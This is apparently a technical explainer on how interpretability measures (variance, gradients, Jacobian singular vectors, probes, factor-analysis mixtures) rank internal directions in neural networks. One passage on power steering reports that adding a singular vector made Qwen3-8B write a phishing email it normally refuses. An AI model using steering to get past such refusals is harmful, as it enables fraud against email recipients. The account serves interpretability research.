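# How the choice of importance measure shapes which internal subspaces interpretability finds

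## What makes a direction important, and why the answer depends on the measure

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Much of its evidence concerns activations, the vectors of numbers that a network computes at each layer for each position of its input. In a large language model, each vector contains several thousand numbers, and researchers rarely try to describe them all. They look for a few directions in the space of these vectors and report that the model stores a concept or carries out part of a computation there.

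Finding important directions requires an importance measure, a rule that scores every direction so that the top-scoring ones can be reported. Some common measures score how much the activations vary along a direction, while others score how strongly the output responds when the activations are pushed along it. Different measures can give almost perpendicular directions for the same network. With some measures, the directions also change when the network's internal activations are rescaled in a way that leaves every output the same.

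### Activations, directions and subspaces

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) introduced this picture in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, where the running vector is called the "residual stream". According to Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), this vector starts out with hardly any information except which token it belongs to. After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the residual stream into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

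An activation h with d numbers is a point in a d-dimensional space. A direction is a line through that space, represented by a vector v of length one. A researcher can read the activation's coordinate along v by multiplying the matching entries of v and h and adding the products. The researcher can also write to the activation by adding a multiple of v to h, which moves it along v.

Several directions span a subspace, as two directions span a plane. *Talking Heads*, a study of how the layers of language models communicate, shows that early layers write features into low-dimensional subspaces, which later layers read. One such subspace in GPT-2 has three dimensions.

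### Variance, slope and KL divergence

The variance along v is the average squared difference between each input's coordinate along v and the mean coordinate over many inputs. Its square root, the standard deviation, has the same units as the coordinate. A large variance means that the coordinate takes very different values on different inputs, but it doesn't measure whether any later layer depends on those values.

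A slope is the change in an output per unit of change in the activation, for a change so small that the response is proportional to it. If adding 0.001 along v raises the output by 0.02, the slope along v is 20. The slopes of one output along all coordinates form its gradient, and the gradients of many outputs form a matrix called the Jacobian. A slope describes only the neighbourhood of one activation, so predictions based on it may be quite wrong ten units away.

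KL divergence compares two probability distributions p and q. It takes the logarithm of p's probability divided by q's for each outcome, then averages these logarithms, weighting each outcome by its probability under p. It is zero when the distributions agree. For example, if a model gives two tokens a 50% chance each and a push on the activation shifts these to 55% and 45%, the KL divergence from the old distribution to the new one is 0.0050. A shift to 60% and 40% gives 0.0204, so doubling the shift roughly quadruples the divergence. KL divergence therefore behaves like a squared length for small pushes.

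### One formula for most of the measures

Variance is a square too, and so is a squared slope. This allows a single formula to cover most importance measures:

score(v) = v′Mv / v′Rv

M and R are square matrices with one row and one column for each coordinate of the activation. We compute v′Mv by multiplying each pair of entries of v by the matching entry of M and adding up the results. M defines what counts as an effect, while R sets the units by defining what counts as a step of standard length. When R is the identity matrix, v′Rv is the ordinary (Euclidean) squared length of v. The best directions solve Mv = λRv, where λ is the score.

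In the table, C is the covariance matrix of the activations, which contains the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair. S is the average of J′J over many inputs, where J is the Jacobian, so it contains squared slopes.

| What the score captures | M | R |
|---|---|---|
| Variance (principal component analysis) | C | identity |
| Sensitivity of the output to a small push | S | identity |
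| Effect of a typical natural change | S | inverse of C |
| Small-push change in output probabilities | G, defined below | identity |
| Separation of two classes (linear discriminant analysis) | covariance of the class averages | covariance within classes |

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) measures importance by sensitivity. The researchers first standardized the model's 256-coordinate activation, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, so a unit step along any coordinate was one standard deviation. They then computed the Jacobian J of the model's prediction head for 8,000 events, averaged J′J, and ranked the eigenvectors of the average by eigenvalue. They kept only the directions that reappeared on a separate set of events.

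The row for natural changes has a longer history outside machine learning. In some fluid flows, disturbances with very little energy control what the flow does next, but principal component analysis discards them because they vary little. In *Model Reduction for Nonlinear Systems by Balanced Truncation*, Otto, Padovan and Rowley (2022) chose which directions to keep using both their variance and the output's sensitivity to them. They proved, under a Gaussian assumption, that the product of the two bounds the error from discarding the rest. A direction is therefore safe to drop if it hardly varies or hardly affects the output, unless the other factor is large enough to compensate.

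For output probabilities, M becomes the pullback Fisher metric G, which combines the Jacobian with the model's current next-token distribution. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, define sensitivity along v as the square root of v′Gv. They predict that a push of size α along v produces a KL divergence of (α²/2) v′Gv. They found that this prediction closely matched the measured divergence for 64 random directions at 14 strengths, from 0.3 to 128, in four language models.

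Some measures do not fit the form v′Mv, which has the same value for v and −v and quadruples when v doubles. For example, a large intervention can have a large effect in one direction and none in the opposite one, or no effect until it crosses a threshold.

### A worked example with four coordinates

Consider an invented activation with four independent coordinates, each with an average of zero. On natural inputs h1 has a standard deviation of 10, h2 of 1, and h3 of 0.01. The fourth, h4, takes every value between −1 and 1 with equal probability. The rest of the network computes

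y = h2 + 20 h3 + 50 max(0, h4 − 2)

The last term is zero unless h4 exceeds 2, which never happens on a natural input.

| | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 10 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Slope of y on natural inputs | 0 | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Slope × standard deviation | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Average change in y after adding 10 | 0 | 10 | 200 | 400 |

h1 ranks first by variance, with 98.7% of the total, so it is a good choice for reconstructing the activation from a single number. However, the output does not depend on h1.

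The most important coordinate by gradient is h3, with a slope of 20. But h3 typically changes by only 0.01 across natural inputs, which shifts y by 0.2, while a typical change in h2 shifts y by 1. As a result, h2 accounts for 96% of the variance in y across natural inputs and h3 for the other 4%. Fixing h2 at its average removes most of the variation in y, whereas fixing h3 at its average removes very little.

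Steering means adding a chosen vector to an activation to change behaviour. If an experimenter adds 10 units to one coordinate at a time, h4 has the largest effect. This moves h4 from its natural range to between 9 and 11, past the threshold, and y rises by 400 on average. Subtracting 10 units from h4 has no effect. For pushes below about 3.3 units, h3 has a larger effect than h4. If the experimenter instead moves each coordinate by one of its own standard deviations, h4 never exceeds 1.58, so it has no effect, and h2 again has the largest effect.

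So four reasonable procedures give four different answers, and the differences don't come from noise, error or poor training. Each row of the table is correct for the change it describes.

The scores so far cover only the four axes, but a real search covers every direction. The direction of greatest slope is the gradient, (0, 1, 20, 0), which lies 3° from the h3 axis. The direction with the greatest natural effect is the gradient multiplied by the covariance matrix, (0, 1, 0.002, 0), which lies almost exactly along the h2 axis. These two directions are 87° apart.

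Trained networks contain similar splits. In one attention head (a component that moves information between positions) of the vision-language model IDEFICS, *AROMA* (2026) found four directions that held 91% of the output's sensitivity but only about 4% of the activation's squared length. None of 10,000 random four-dimensional subspaces held as much sensitivity. These four directions are somewhat like h3. Both percentages are measured with Euclidean length, though, so both depend on the units of the head's activations.

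No general law relates a direction's variance to its sensitivity. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, prove with a two-dimensional counterexample that a direction selected by averaging Jacobians may carry arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance. The four-coordinate example shows why, since raising the standard deviation of h1 from 10 to a million changes none of the slopes. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026), which defines both a variance matrix and a sensitivity matrix, likewise notes that high variance implies neither high nor low sensitivity.

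### Changing the units of one coordinate

Now suppose the network stores h3 on a scale a hundred times larger. The new coordinate, k3 = 100 h3, has a standard deviation of 1, and the next layer compensates with a smaller weight:

y = h2 + 0.2 k3 + 50 max(0, h4 − 2)

Every input still produces the same output, but the slope along the third coordinate has fallen from 20 to 0.2, so h2 now has the largest slope. Adding 10 units to the third coordinate now changes y by 2 instead of 200. A typical natural change in that coordinate still changes y by 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.

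Variance, like slope, depends on scale. After this particular change, h1 still has the largest variance, but if the network had stored h1 on a scale a hundred times smaller, its standard deviation would be 0.1 and h2 would rank first.

Multiplying a coordinate by 100 multiplies its variance by 10,000 and divides its squared slope by 10,000, so their product is unchanged. Otto and colleagues give the general rule for any invertible linear change of coordinates, including changes that mix coordinates together. If old and new activations are related by h = T h̃, then C = T C̃ T′ and S = (T⁻¹)′ S̃ T⁻¹. The inverse of C transforms the same way as S, so a score with S in the numerator and the inverse of C in the denominator has the same value in both coordinate systems. The identity matrix, which defines Euclidean length, does not transform that way, so a researcher who uses Euclidean length before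 and after the change is in effect using two different measures of length.

In the new coordinates, the direction of greatest slope and the direction of greatest natural effect are both (0, 1, 0.2, 0), so the 87° angle between them in the old coordinates came entirely from the units of h3.

Real models have this freedom. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) points out that any invertible linear change to a hidden layer leaves the predictions unchanged if the downstream computation compensates for it. To isolate the role of R, one of the paper's experiments computes the activation change that achieves a given objective with the least disturbance to the output, then repeats the calculation in randomly altered coordinates. Transforming R along with the coordinates recovers the original direction to within 10⁻¹², while resetting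 R to the identity changes the result by an amount comparable to its own size.

Training may have made a network's coordinates meaningful, but that is only a weak reason to think that moving one unit along h3 is comparable to moving one unit along h2. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) report that individual coordinates of the residual stream should have no special significance in theory but do have some in practice. They provisionally attribute this to the Adam optimizer, a training algorithm that normalizes each dimension separately. If this explanation is right, the coordinates carry traces of how the network learned.

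The usual remedy is to standardize. *NeuralSens* (2020) advises normalizing a network's inputs before comparing derivatives, because differences in scale can make the results misleading. *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* (2019) recommends multiplying the average absolute slope by the variable's standard deviation when scales differ, as in the third row of the example's table. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025) goes further by also replacing each input value with its rank within the sample.

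The problem can be severe in language models, because a few coordinates take enormous values. These coordinates play the same role as h1. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) describes a test that failed in the Llama and Qwen model families for this reason. The test compared a candidate direction with random directions drawn to match the covariance of the activations. The huge coordinates dominated that covariance, so nearly all the random directions pointed along them and looked alike, and the test could not distinguish a special direction from an ordinary one. The same coordinates made two separately derived directions in Qwen, one for "ethics" and one for "moral", appear nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.90. The remedy was to exclude the "sink" tokens, which tend to have extreme activations, and then divide each dimension by its standard deviation,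 estimated from inputs of matching format and position.

Standardizing also has drawbacks. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation corrects for stretched axes but not for mixtures of axes; correcting for both requires the full covariance matrix. The standard deviations also depend on the chosen sample of inputs, so a different collection of texts gives a different R. Using the inverse of C as the metric assumes that importance means importance under naturally occurring variation. That assumption excludes the behavior that matters to someone worried about what h4 might do under unusual conditions.

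### Comparing two subspaces

When two measures each return a single direction, the cosine of the angle between the two lines measures their agreement, from 0 if the lines are perpendicular to 1 if they are the same. Comparing subspaces with several dimensions requires a set of principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between unit vectors that are perpendicular to the vectors already used from their own subspace, and the process ends when the smaller subspace has no dimensions left. In practice, one computes the angles from matrices A and B, whose columns are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces. The singular values of A′B are the cosines of the angles.

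In the original four-coordinate example, h1 and h2 have the largest variance, and h3 and h2 have the largest slope. The planes spanned by these pairs have principal angles of 0° and 90° because they share the h2 axis and their remaining directions, h1 and h3, are orthogonal. A single averaged overlap of one half would not show this.

For two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space, the average squared cosine is k/d. Two random lines in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so two directions can overlap far more than expected by chance and still be mostly different. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), for example, compared a contrastive steering vector, the difference between average activations on two opposed sets of prompts, with the average gradient of the model's preference between answer labels. Their mean cosine was 0.33, an angle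 of about 71°. At equal length, the gradient direction had 1.94 times the steering vector's measured effect on the choice of answer label.

Principal angles also depend on the units of the coordinates. In the original coordinates, the changes (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) are 45° apart. After the rescaling of h3, the second becomes (0, 1, 100, 0) and the angle is about 89°. Replacing the ordinary inner product of u and v with u′Rv removes this dependence, provided R changes with the coordinates.

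Near-ties are another difficulty, because a large angle between directions with almost equal scores is weak evidence about the network. In the rescaled example, h2 and k3 both have a variance of 1, so every direction in their plane is an equally good second principal component, and PCA could find quite different ones in two samples of data.

### The questions on which the definitions part

Choosing a measure partly means choosing which changes to study: only those that occur on natural inputs, or any change an experimenter can impose. For imposed changes, the experimenter must also choose their size and the units used to measure it. The ranks of h2, h3 and h4 depend only on these choices.

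A direction's importance also depends on where sensitivity is measured and how it is averaged. If a direction raises an output with slope 1 on half of all inputs and lowers it with slope 1 on the other half, its average slope is 0 and its average squared slope is 1, so it is irrelevant by the first measure but not by the second. This matters in practice because sensitivity varies a good deal between contexts. Shafran and Geva found that sensitivity at any one context was concentrated in a small subspace, which changed from context to context. The median effective number of directions ranged from 23 to 47 across their four models, about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. It is therefore unclear whether to report one important subspace or a different one for each input.

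A measure of importance must also specify which output it considers. A direction may barely affect the next token but still change a later sentence, or it may shift many probabilities slightly without changing what the model does. Some directions carry information that a probe, a simple model trained to predict a property from activations, can read accurately even though no later layer uses it. Whether such a direction counts as important depends on the measure.

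## Importance as variation and readable information

The simplest way to look for important directions uses only the activations. A direction counts as important if the activations vary a lot along it, or if it separates inputs that have some property from inputs that lack it.

This approach does not require a choice of output. Measures based on slopes or interventions need one, often the probability of the next token, and they can miss information that the model stores for later. An attention head working on the 200th token may read what a layer wrote at the 50th, even if that information had no effect on the prediction at the 50th. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, found separate subspaces in GPT-2 for the current token, the previous token, the position in the text and the general topic, without having to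 guess how the model would use any of them. The approach also takes little compute, since most of the methods below need only forward passes and some linear algebra.

### Four ways to score activations

Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average activation from every activation and computes the covariance matrix C. The first component is the unit vector v with the largest v′Cv. Each later component has the largest variance among the directions perpendicular to the earlier ones. So M is C and R is the identity. If we compress each activation to k numbers, using the first k components loses the least squared length on average.

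PCA uses no labels. If a researcher has labelled inputs, such as true and false statements, the simplest direction is δ, the average activation of one class minus the average of the other. It maximises (v′δ)² / v′v, so M is δδ′ and R is again the identity. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) point out in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that δ is also the contrastive steering vector described earlier, and the direction that other researchers have linked to refusals. δ does not depend on the spread within each class.

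A linear probe multiplies an activation h by a weight vector w and predicts the label from the result, w′h, so the spread within each class matters. A direction along which the class averages differ by 1 is a poor predictor if each class has a standard deviation of 50 along it. Fisher's linear discriminant, a probe with a closed formula, corrects for this spread. M is still δδ′, but R is the covariance within classes, N, and the best weights are w = N⁻¹δ. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no other score separates them better. Logistic regression has the same ideal direction in that case, but it can give a different one when there are fewer examples than dimensions.

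The correction makes a large difference in practice. Sadeghi and Becker tested directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models, after adding a multiple of the identity to N to make it invertible. They measured the probability that a random example with the property scores higher than a random example without it, which is 50% for a useless probe. The best probes reached 96–98%, while the difference of means reached only 60–89%.

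A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few features with positive coefficients. The dictionary often has tens of thousands of entries. Training minimises the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction while keeping most coefficients at zero.

No single M describes this objective, because the value of one feature depends on the others. Suppose the other active features leave a remainder r. Adding a feature with unit vector f, at its best coefficient, reduces the squared error by (f′r)² if f′r is positive and by nothing otherwise. M is then roughly the average of rr′ over the inputs on which the feature is active. R is the identity, because the error is an ordinary Euclidean length. An SAE can therefore find a direction that PCA ranks low if some activations extend far along it. Including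 a direction along which every activation is small barely reduces the error. In the four-coordinate example, leaving out h3 adds about a millionth of the total variance to the error, even though the output's slope is largest along h3.

### Reading a property and writing it

It is tempting to treat a probe's weights as the place where the network stores a property. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain why this is a mistake. Their paper concerns brain recordings, but the mathematics applies to any linear decoder. Suppose we have two measurements:

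x1 = signal + noise

x2 = noise

The best decoder subtracts x2 from x1, so its weights are (1, −1). The weights are equally large, although x2 contains no signal. The signal lies along (1, 0), since raising the signal by 1 raises x1 by 1 and leaves x2 unchanged.

The weight on x2 correctly cancels the noise. If the noise has ten times the standard deviation of the signal, x1 alone has a correlation of only 0.10 with the signal, whereas x1 − x2 recovers it exactly. But the weights are a poor guide to changing the signal. Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises the signal by 1 and leaves the noise unchanged. Adding (1, −1) raises the signal by 2 and lowers the noise by 1, so it also affects any later layer that uses the noise for something else.

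Haufe and colleagues give a formula that converts a decoder's weights into an activation pattern, the direction in which the decoded quantity appears in the data:

a = Cw / (w′Cw)

Each entry of Cw is the covariance between one coordinate and the decoder's output, and w′Cw is the variance of that output. Dividing Cw by w′Cw gives the pattern, which is the vector that best rebuilds the activations, in the least-squares sense, when multiplied by the decoder's output. For several decoders whose weights are the columns of a matrix W, the patterns are the columns of CW(W′CW)⁻¹. In the example, Cw equals (variance of the signal, 0), so the pattern is (1, 0).

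An uninformative measurement can even have the larger weight. In another of their examples, two classes have averages of 1.5 and −1.5 in x1 and the same average in x2, but x1 and x2 are negatively correlated within each class. The correlation with the class label is 0.83 for x1 alone and 0.04 for x2 alone. The optimal weights are proportional to (1, 2), although the pattern is again (1, 0). With these weights, the weighted sum of x1 and x2 has a correlation of 0.92 with the label.

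Penalising large weights helps only partly. In a simulation with 64 measurement channels, Haufe and colleagues compared the weights from logistic regression with the true pattern of the signal. The correlation was 0.44 without a penalty, and 0.65 and 0.76 under two common penalties. Patterns computed from those same weights had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true pattern.

For Fisher's discriminant, the conversion leads back to the difference of means. If p is the share of inputs in one class, the total covariance is C = N + p(1 − p)δδ′. Multiplying it by the weights w = N⁻¹δ gives

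Cw = δ + p(1 − p)(δ′N⁻¹δ)δ

The bracket δ′N⁻¹δ is a single number, so both terms are multiples of δ, and the pattern is proportional to the difference of means. A researcher uses the probe N⁻¹δ to read the property, while δ describes how the activations change when the property does, so the two are not competing estimates of one direction.

The angle between the two vectors depends on the units, like the 87° angle in the four-coordinate example. If N is invertible, there are coordinates in which N is the identity, and in those coordinates the two vectors coincide.

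In a language model's usual coordinates, the angle between a probe's weights and its pattern can be large. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained 150 probes on activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B as they reasoned step by step. Each probe predicted whether patching an activation into a run without the reasoning would lead to the right answer. The median cosine between the weights and the patterns was only 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen, or angles of 73° and 77°. Between the patterns and the differences of means, it was 0.99. The weights were also less stable than the patterns. Among five versions of a probe trained on different questions, the least similar pair of weight vectors had a median cosine of 0.82 in Llama and 0.84 in Qwen, compared with 0.99 for the patterns.

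A pattern can also pick up other things that correlate with the label. If true statements in a dataset tend to be longer than false ones, the pattern for truth will include length. Haufe and colleagues warn that a strong artefact can dominate a pattern even if it correlates only slightly with the label. The few enormous coordinates in many language models could well have this effect.

### Regions with their own subspaces

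The four measures above return one set of directions for all inputs, which may be too simple. Mehrafarin and Konstas built a separate steering direction for each question, using activations already known to produce the right answer. This raised Llama's average accuracy from 46% to 85%. When they averaged the directions over all questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46%.

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide activation space into regions and give each region its own subspace. Their method, a mixture of factor analyzers, builds on factor analysis, a relative of PCA. Factor analysis models an activation as

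h = μ + Lz + e

Here μ is the centre, z contains a few hidden factors, L describes how each factor moves the activation, and e is noise that is independent across coordinates. The covariance is LL′ + Ψ, where Ψ is the diagonal matrix of noise variances. The method thus separates variation that several coordinates share from variation specific to one. PCA ranks h1 first in the four-coordinate example, but factor analysis would assign all of h1's variance to Ψ, because h1 varies independently of the other coordinates. Factor analysis is also less sensitive to units, since rescaling a coordinate rescales the matching row of L and entry of Ψ. Roughly, LL′ takes the place of M, and Ψ takes the place of R.

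In the mixture, each region has its own μ and L, and all regions share Ψ. Training maximises the likelihood of the observed activations. It determines the subspace spanned by the columns of L but not the individual columns, because rotating the factors leaves LL′ unchanged. Reading and writing are separate here too, since estimating the factors involves the inverse of Ψ, while L converts the factors back into activations.

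Shafran and colleagues trained 12 mixtures on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with 100 million activations, 10 factors per region and 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions. Some regions were narrow, such as one containing the word "National", whose factors separated historic registers, sports leagues and government committees. Others covered a broad topic such as film genres. Topics often extended across several regions. With a language model as judge, 61% of 670 regions shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% shared a theme with all three.

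They also compared the mixtures with SAEs. By their measure, interpretable parts made up 96% of a mixture's reconstruction and 29% of an SAE's. This gap is hard to interpret because the two methods were judged differently. The mixture splits an activation into only two parts, a centre and an offset, and human annotators judged the offset by comparing its nearest neighbours with distant ones. For the SAEs, a language model compared many features with their published descriptions. The methods were closer in reconstruction error. Shafran and colleagues write that the SAEs did better in all settings, but in their figures the 32,000-region mixtures had lower error at two of the four layers.

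A benchmark tests whether the subspaces affect the model's answers. The experimenter swaps part of an activation between two inputs and checks whether the answer changes as predicted. Three of the four tests concern facts about an entity, and the fourth concerns the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. A mask trained on labelled examples selects which parts of the mixture to swap, so only the decomposition is unsupervised. Distributed alignment search (DAS), by contrast, learns its subspace directly from the results of such swaps.

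| Accuracy (%) | PCA | SAE | Mixture | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma: continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma: language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma: country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma: answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama: continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama: language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama: country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
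| Llama: answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

The mixture beat PCA and SAEs on every entity test and slightly beat DAS on continents. Part of its advantage may come from its training data, because Shafran and colleagues fitted new, smaller mixtures to the benchmark's own training examples.

It is less clear that dividing the space into regions helped. A single factor analysis of the same rank did equally well on the entity tests but reached only about 35% on answer position. Shafran and colleagues take that low score as support for local structure. But PCA, which also uses one set of directions for the whole space, scored 78% and 74% on the same test. Removing the factors and keeping only the centres provides a better argument for the regions. In Gemma, this barely changed the entity scores but cut the answer-position score from 80% to 39%. So the region alone was enough to identify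 an entity's continent, while the answer's position depended on variation within regions.

A mixture describes only the kinds of activation in its training data. It assigns an unusual activation to one of the existing regions even if none fits well. It is therefore poor at finding directions like h4, which matter only when the activation leaves its normal range.

### A partition of the whole space

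Huang and Hahn's method (ICLR 2026) uses the same subspaces for every input, but each subspace has many dimensions. It rotates the activation space and divides the rotated coordinates into blocks that together cover the whole space. Ideally, each block contains one variable with mutually exclusive values, such as the previous token, which cannot be both "the" and "under".

For every activation, the method finds the nearest other activation within each block. Training then adjusts the rotation to minimize these distances. If a block contains only the previous token, two texts with the same previous token have almost the same activation there, even if they differ otherwise. If the block also contains part of the topic, a close neighbour must match in both, so close neighbours are rarer. Each block starts with at least 32 dimensions, and the method merges two blocks if they remain strongly dependent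 on each other. This objective scores whole subspaces by distance, so it has no M. But it still relies on Euclidean length, and blocks with a large variance contribute most to the total.

Huang and Hahn first tried the method on a toy network that compressed 40 features, in two independent groups, into 12 dimensions. The method recovered the two groups' subspaces almost perfectly from the activations alone.

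For GPT-2 Small, they used circuits that other researchers had mapped. In five tests, they patched one subspace at a time and measured how concentrated the effects were using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all subspaces have the same effect and close to 1 if one subspace accounts for nearly all of the total effect. The partition averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for clusters of SAE features, 0.38 and 0.32 for two versions of PCA, and 0.21 for a random rotation.

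These averages include scores that divide each effect by the subspace's dimension or variance. Without that adjustment, the SAE clusters did better on two of the five tests. One of the two was on the name of a sentence's subject, where they scored 0.74 against 0.50. Huang and Hahn chose the method's settings using these same tests, so the 0.71 is probably somewhat too high.

They then gave Qwen2.5-1.5B texts that contradicted its knowledge, such as one stating that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. The model repeated the text's version about 60% of the time. When they patched a 256-dimensional subspace with activations from a prompt about an invented person, this rose to 100%. Patching the same subspace with activations from a prompt that disrupted only the link to the earlier text did not make the model answer from memory more often. Another, 64-dimensional subspace affected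 only the use of the text. PCA and the other baselines typically gave subspaces that affected both.

Huang and Hahn could not find a clear meaning for some of the smaller subspaces. They suggest that the rotation may need more training, or that the method should not force all meaningful subspaces to be perpendicular. Some of these subspaces may also contain variation that the model never uses, which distances between activations cannot distinguish from variation that it does use.

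## Importance as sensitivity: gradients and Jacobians

A researcher can test whether later layers respond to a direction by moving the activation slightly along it and measuring the change in those layers. In the four-coordinate example, h1 has the most variance but scores zero on this measure.

Sensitivity also needs no labels, so nobody has to guess which concepts to look for. It describes an effect of the activation on the output, whereas a probe finds only a correlation. It takes little compute because backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, gives the slope of one output along every coordinate in a single backward pass. Changing several thousand coordinates one at a time would take several thousand forward passes.

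### The singular value decomposition

Suppose an activation h at one layer affects an activation z at a later layer. The Jacobian J has a row for each coordinate of z and a column for each coordinate of h. Adding a small vector δ to h changes z by approximately Jδ.

The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits this matrix into three:

J = UΣV′

The columns of V are the right singular vectors v1, v2, …, which are perpendicular directions at the earlier layer. The columns of U are the left singular vectors u1, u2, …, which are perpendicular directions at the later layer. The diagonal of Σ contains the singular values σ1 ≥ σ2 ≥ … ≥ 0, and its other entries are zero. Since J vᵢ = σᵢ uᵢ, a small step along vᵢ moves z along uᵢ by σᵢ times the length of the step. Among small steps of the same length, a step along v1 moves z furthest, and each later vᵢ is the direction that moves z furthest among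 those perpendicular to the previous ones. The squared length of Jv is v′J′Jv, so M is J′J, R is the identity, and the score of vᵢ is σᵢ².

Scoring coordinates separately can hide differences in sensitivity between other directions. For example, if the Jacobian has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), a unit push on the first coordinate changes z by (3, 4), and a unit push on the second changes it by (0, 5). Both changes have length 5, so the two coordinates look equally important. But a unit push along the right singular directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), moves z by 6.7 and 2.2 respectively, a threefold difference.

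In a language model, J has millions of entries, but researchers can find its leading singular vectors without computing every entry. Power iteration starts from a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by J′J, which scales the component along vᵢ by σᵢ² each time. The component with the largest singular value soon dominates. In the example, the squared singular values are 45 and 5. If we start from the first coordinate axis, 45° away from v₁, one multiplication reduces the angle to 6.3° and a second reduces it to 0.7°.

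### Power steering

Omar Ayyub's *Power Steering* uses right singular vectors as steering vectors. Finding the top 12 for one pair of layers takes about 15 passes through the model, few enough that covering every pair is practical. Doing so for Qwen3-8B on a single prompt took about half an hour on eight GPUs.

That prompt asked for a phishing email, which the model normally refuses to write. Adding the top singular vector at any of several source layers made it comply. The target layer mattered little. For source layer 14, the top vectors for target layers 19 and 27 had a cosine similarity of 0.96. However, the vectors from different source layers pointed in different directions, and several perpendicular vectors from a single pair of layers could each make the model comply. A high singular value therefore doesn't identify a single refusal direction, even within a layer.

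Ayyub also tested Qwen3-1.7B-Base on arithmetic questions such as "a=5+6, b=2+7, what is a*b?" The model got about 6% right, because it copied the pattern of the worked examples instead of calculating. The best vector from 378 pairs of layers made it write out the steps, and accuracy rose to 90%. Choosing the best of so many vectors may inflate that score, but the same vector also raised accuracy on two-digit addition from 0% to 71% and on problems with three variables from 6% to 85%. On hard word problems, accuracy fell from 79% to 68%. The model could already multiply two numbers directly with 97.5% accuracy, so the vector may mainly have helped it parse the question format.

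*Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (Ayyub and Strand, ICML 2026) compares power steering with two other methods on Qwen3-14B. MELBO uses nonlinear optimisation to find the push of a given length that changes a later layer most, and power steering is its linear approximation. Contrastive activation addition uses the difference of means, δ. Across seven evaluations of risky behaviour, power steering and MELBO both had stronger effects than δ. The linear approximation lost little, since power steering was close to MELBO when measured by the model's preference between answers and only modestly worse in generated text. In Ayyub's own tests, though, strong pushes along the vectors from both methods often left the model without a clear answer, while pushes along δ never did.

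Ayyub got the most consistent results with pushes 35% as long as the residual stream vector, which is large enough that a linear approximation is only rough. The approximation predicts equal and opposite effects for v and −v, but many vectors changed the output with only one sign. Lower-ranked vectors also sometimes changed the output probabilities more than the top one. One likely reason is that a singular value measures the length of the change at the target layer, and much of that change may have little effect on what later layers compute.

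Singular vectors also change from input to input. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (ICML 2025) instead learns fixed dictionaries of features for the input and output of a model component. Dictionary training pushes most entries of the Jacobian between the two sets of features towards zero, so that each output feature depends on only a few input features. The Jacobians became sparser in trained language models than in the same models with random weights, which suggests that training the language model produces some of this structure.

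### Averaging squared slopes

We can get one set of directions for many inputs by averaging J′J over them, which gives the matrix S. If the network has a single output with gradient g, then J′J is gg′, and S is called the average gradient outer product.

*Active subspace methods in theory and practice* (Constantine, Dow and Wang, 2013) uses this matrix, S, to simplify functions of many variables. Each eigenvalue is the average squared slope along its eigenvector, and the leading eigenvectors span the "active subspace". If an eigenvalue is zero, the function is constant along that direction throughout its domain. If the function depends only on one weighted sum of its inputs, S has a single nonzero eigenvalue, and a nonzero gradient at one point is enough to find the direction.

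*Shared active subspace for multivariate vector-valued functions* (2024) likens the method to PCA on the gradients. Unlike PCA, the method does not subtract the mean gradient first, so a large slope that is the same on every input still counts.

Some evidence suggests that training aligns a network's weights with these directions. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) compared S at the input of a layer with W′W, where W is the layer's weight matrix, and found them roughly proportional in trained networks. Part of the match is automatic, because the gradient at a layer's input is W′ multiplied by the gradient just after W. But the match was closer in the settings where theory predicts that networks learn features.

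The gradients in S can come from a model other than the network under study. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) trains a separate nonlinear predictor to recognise a concept from a language model's activations, then uses the top eigenvectors of the predictor's S as concept vectors. These vectors describe what the predictor relies on, so as evidence about the language model, they are more like a probe's weights than a measure of the language model's own sensitivity.

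### A test with human ratings

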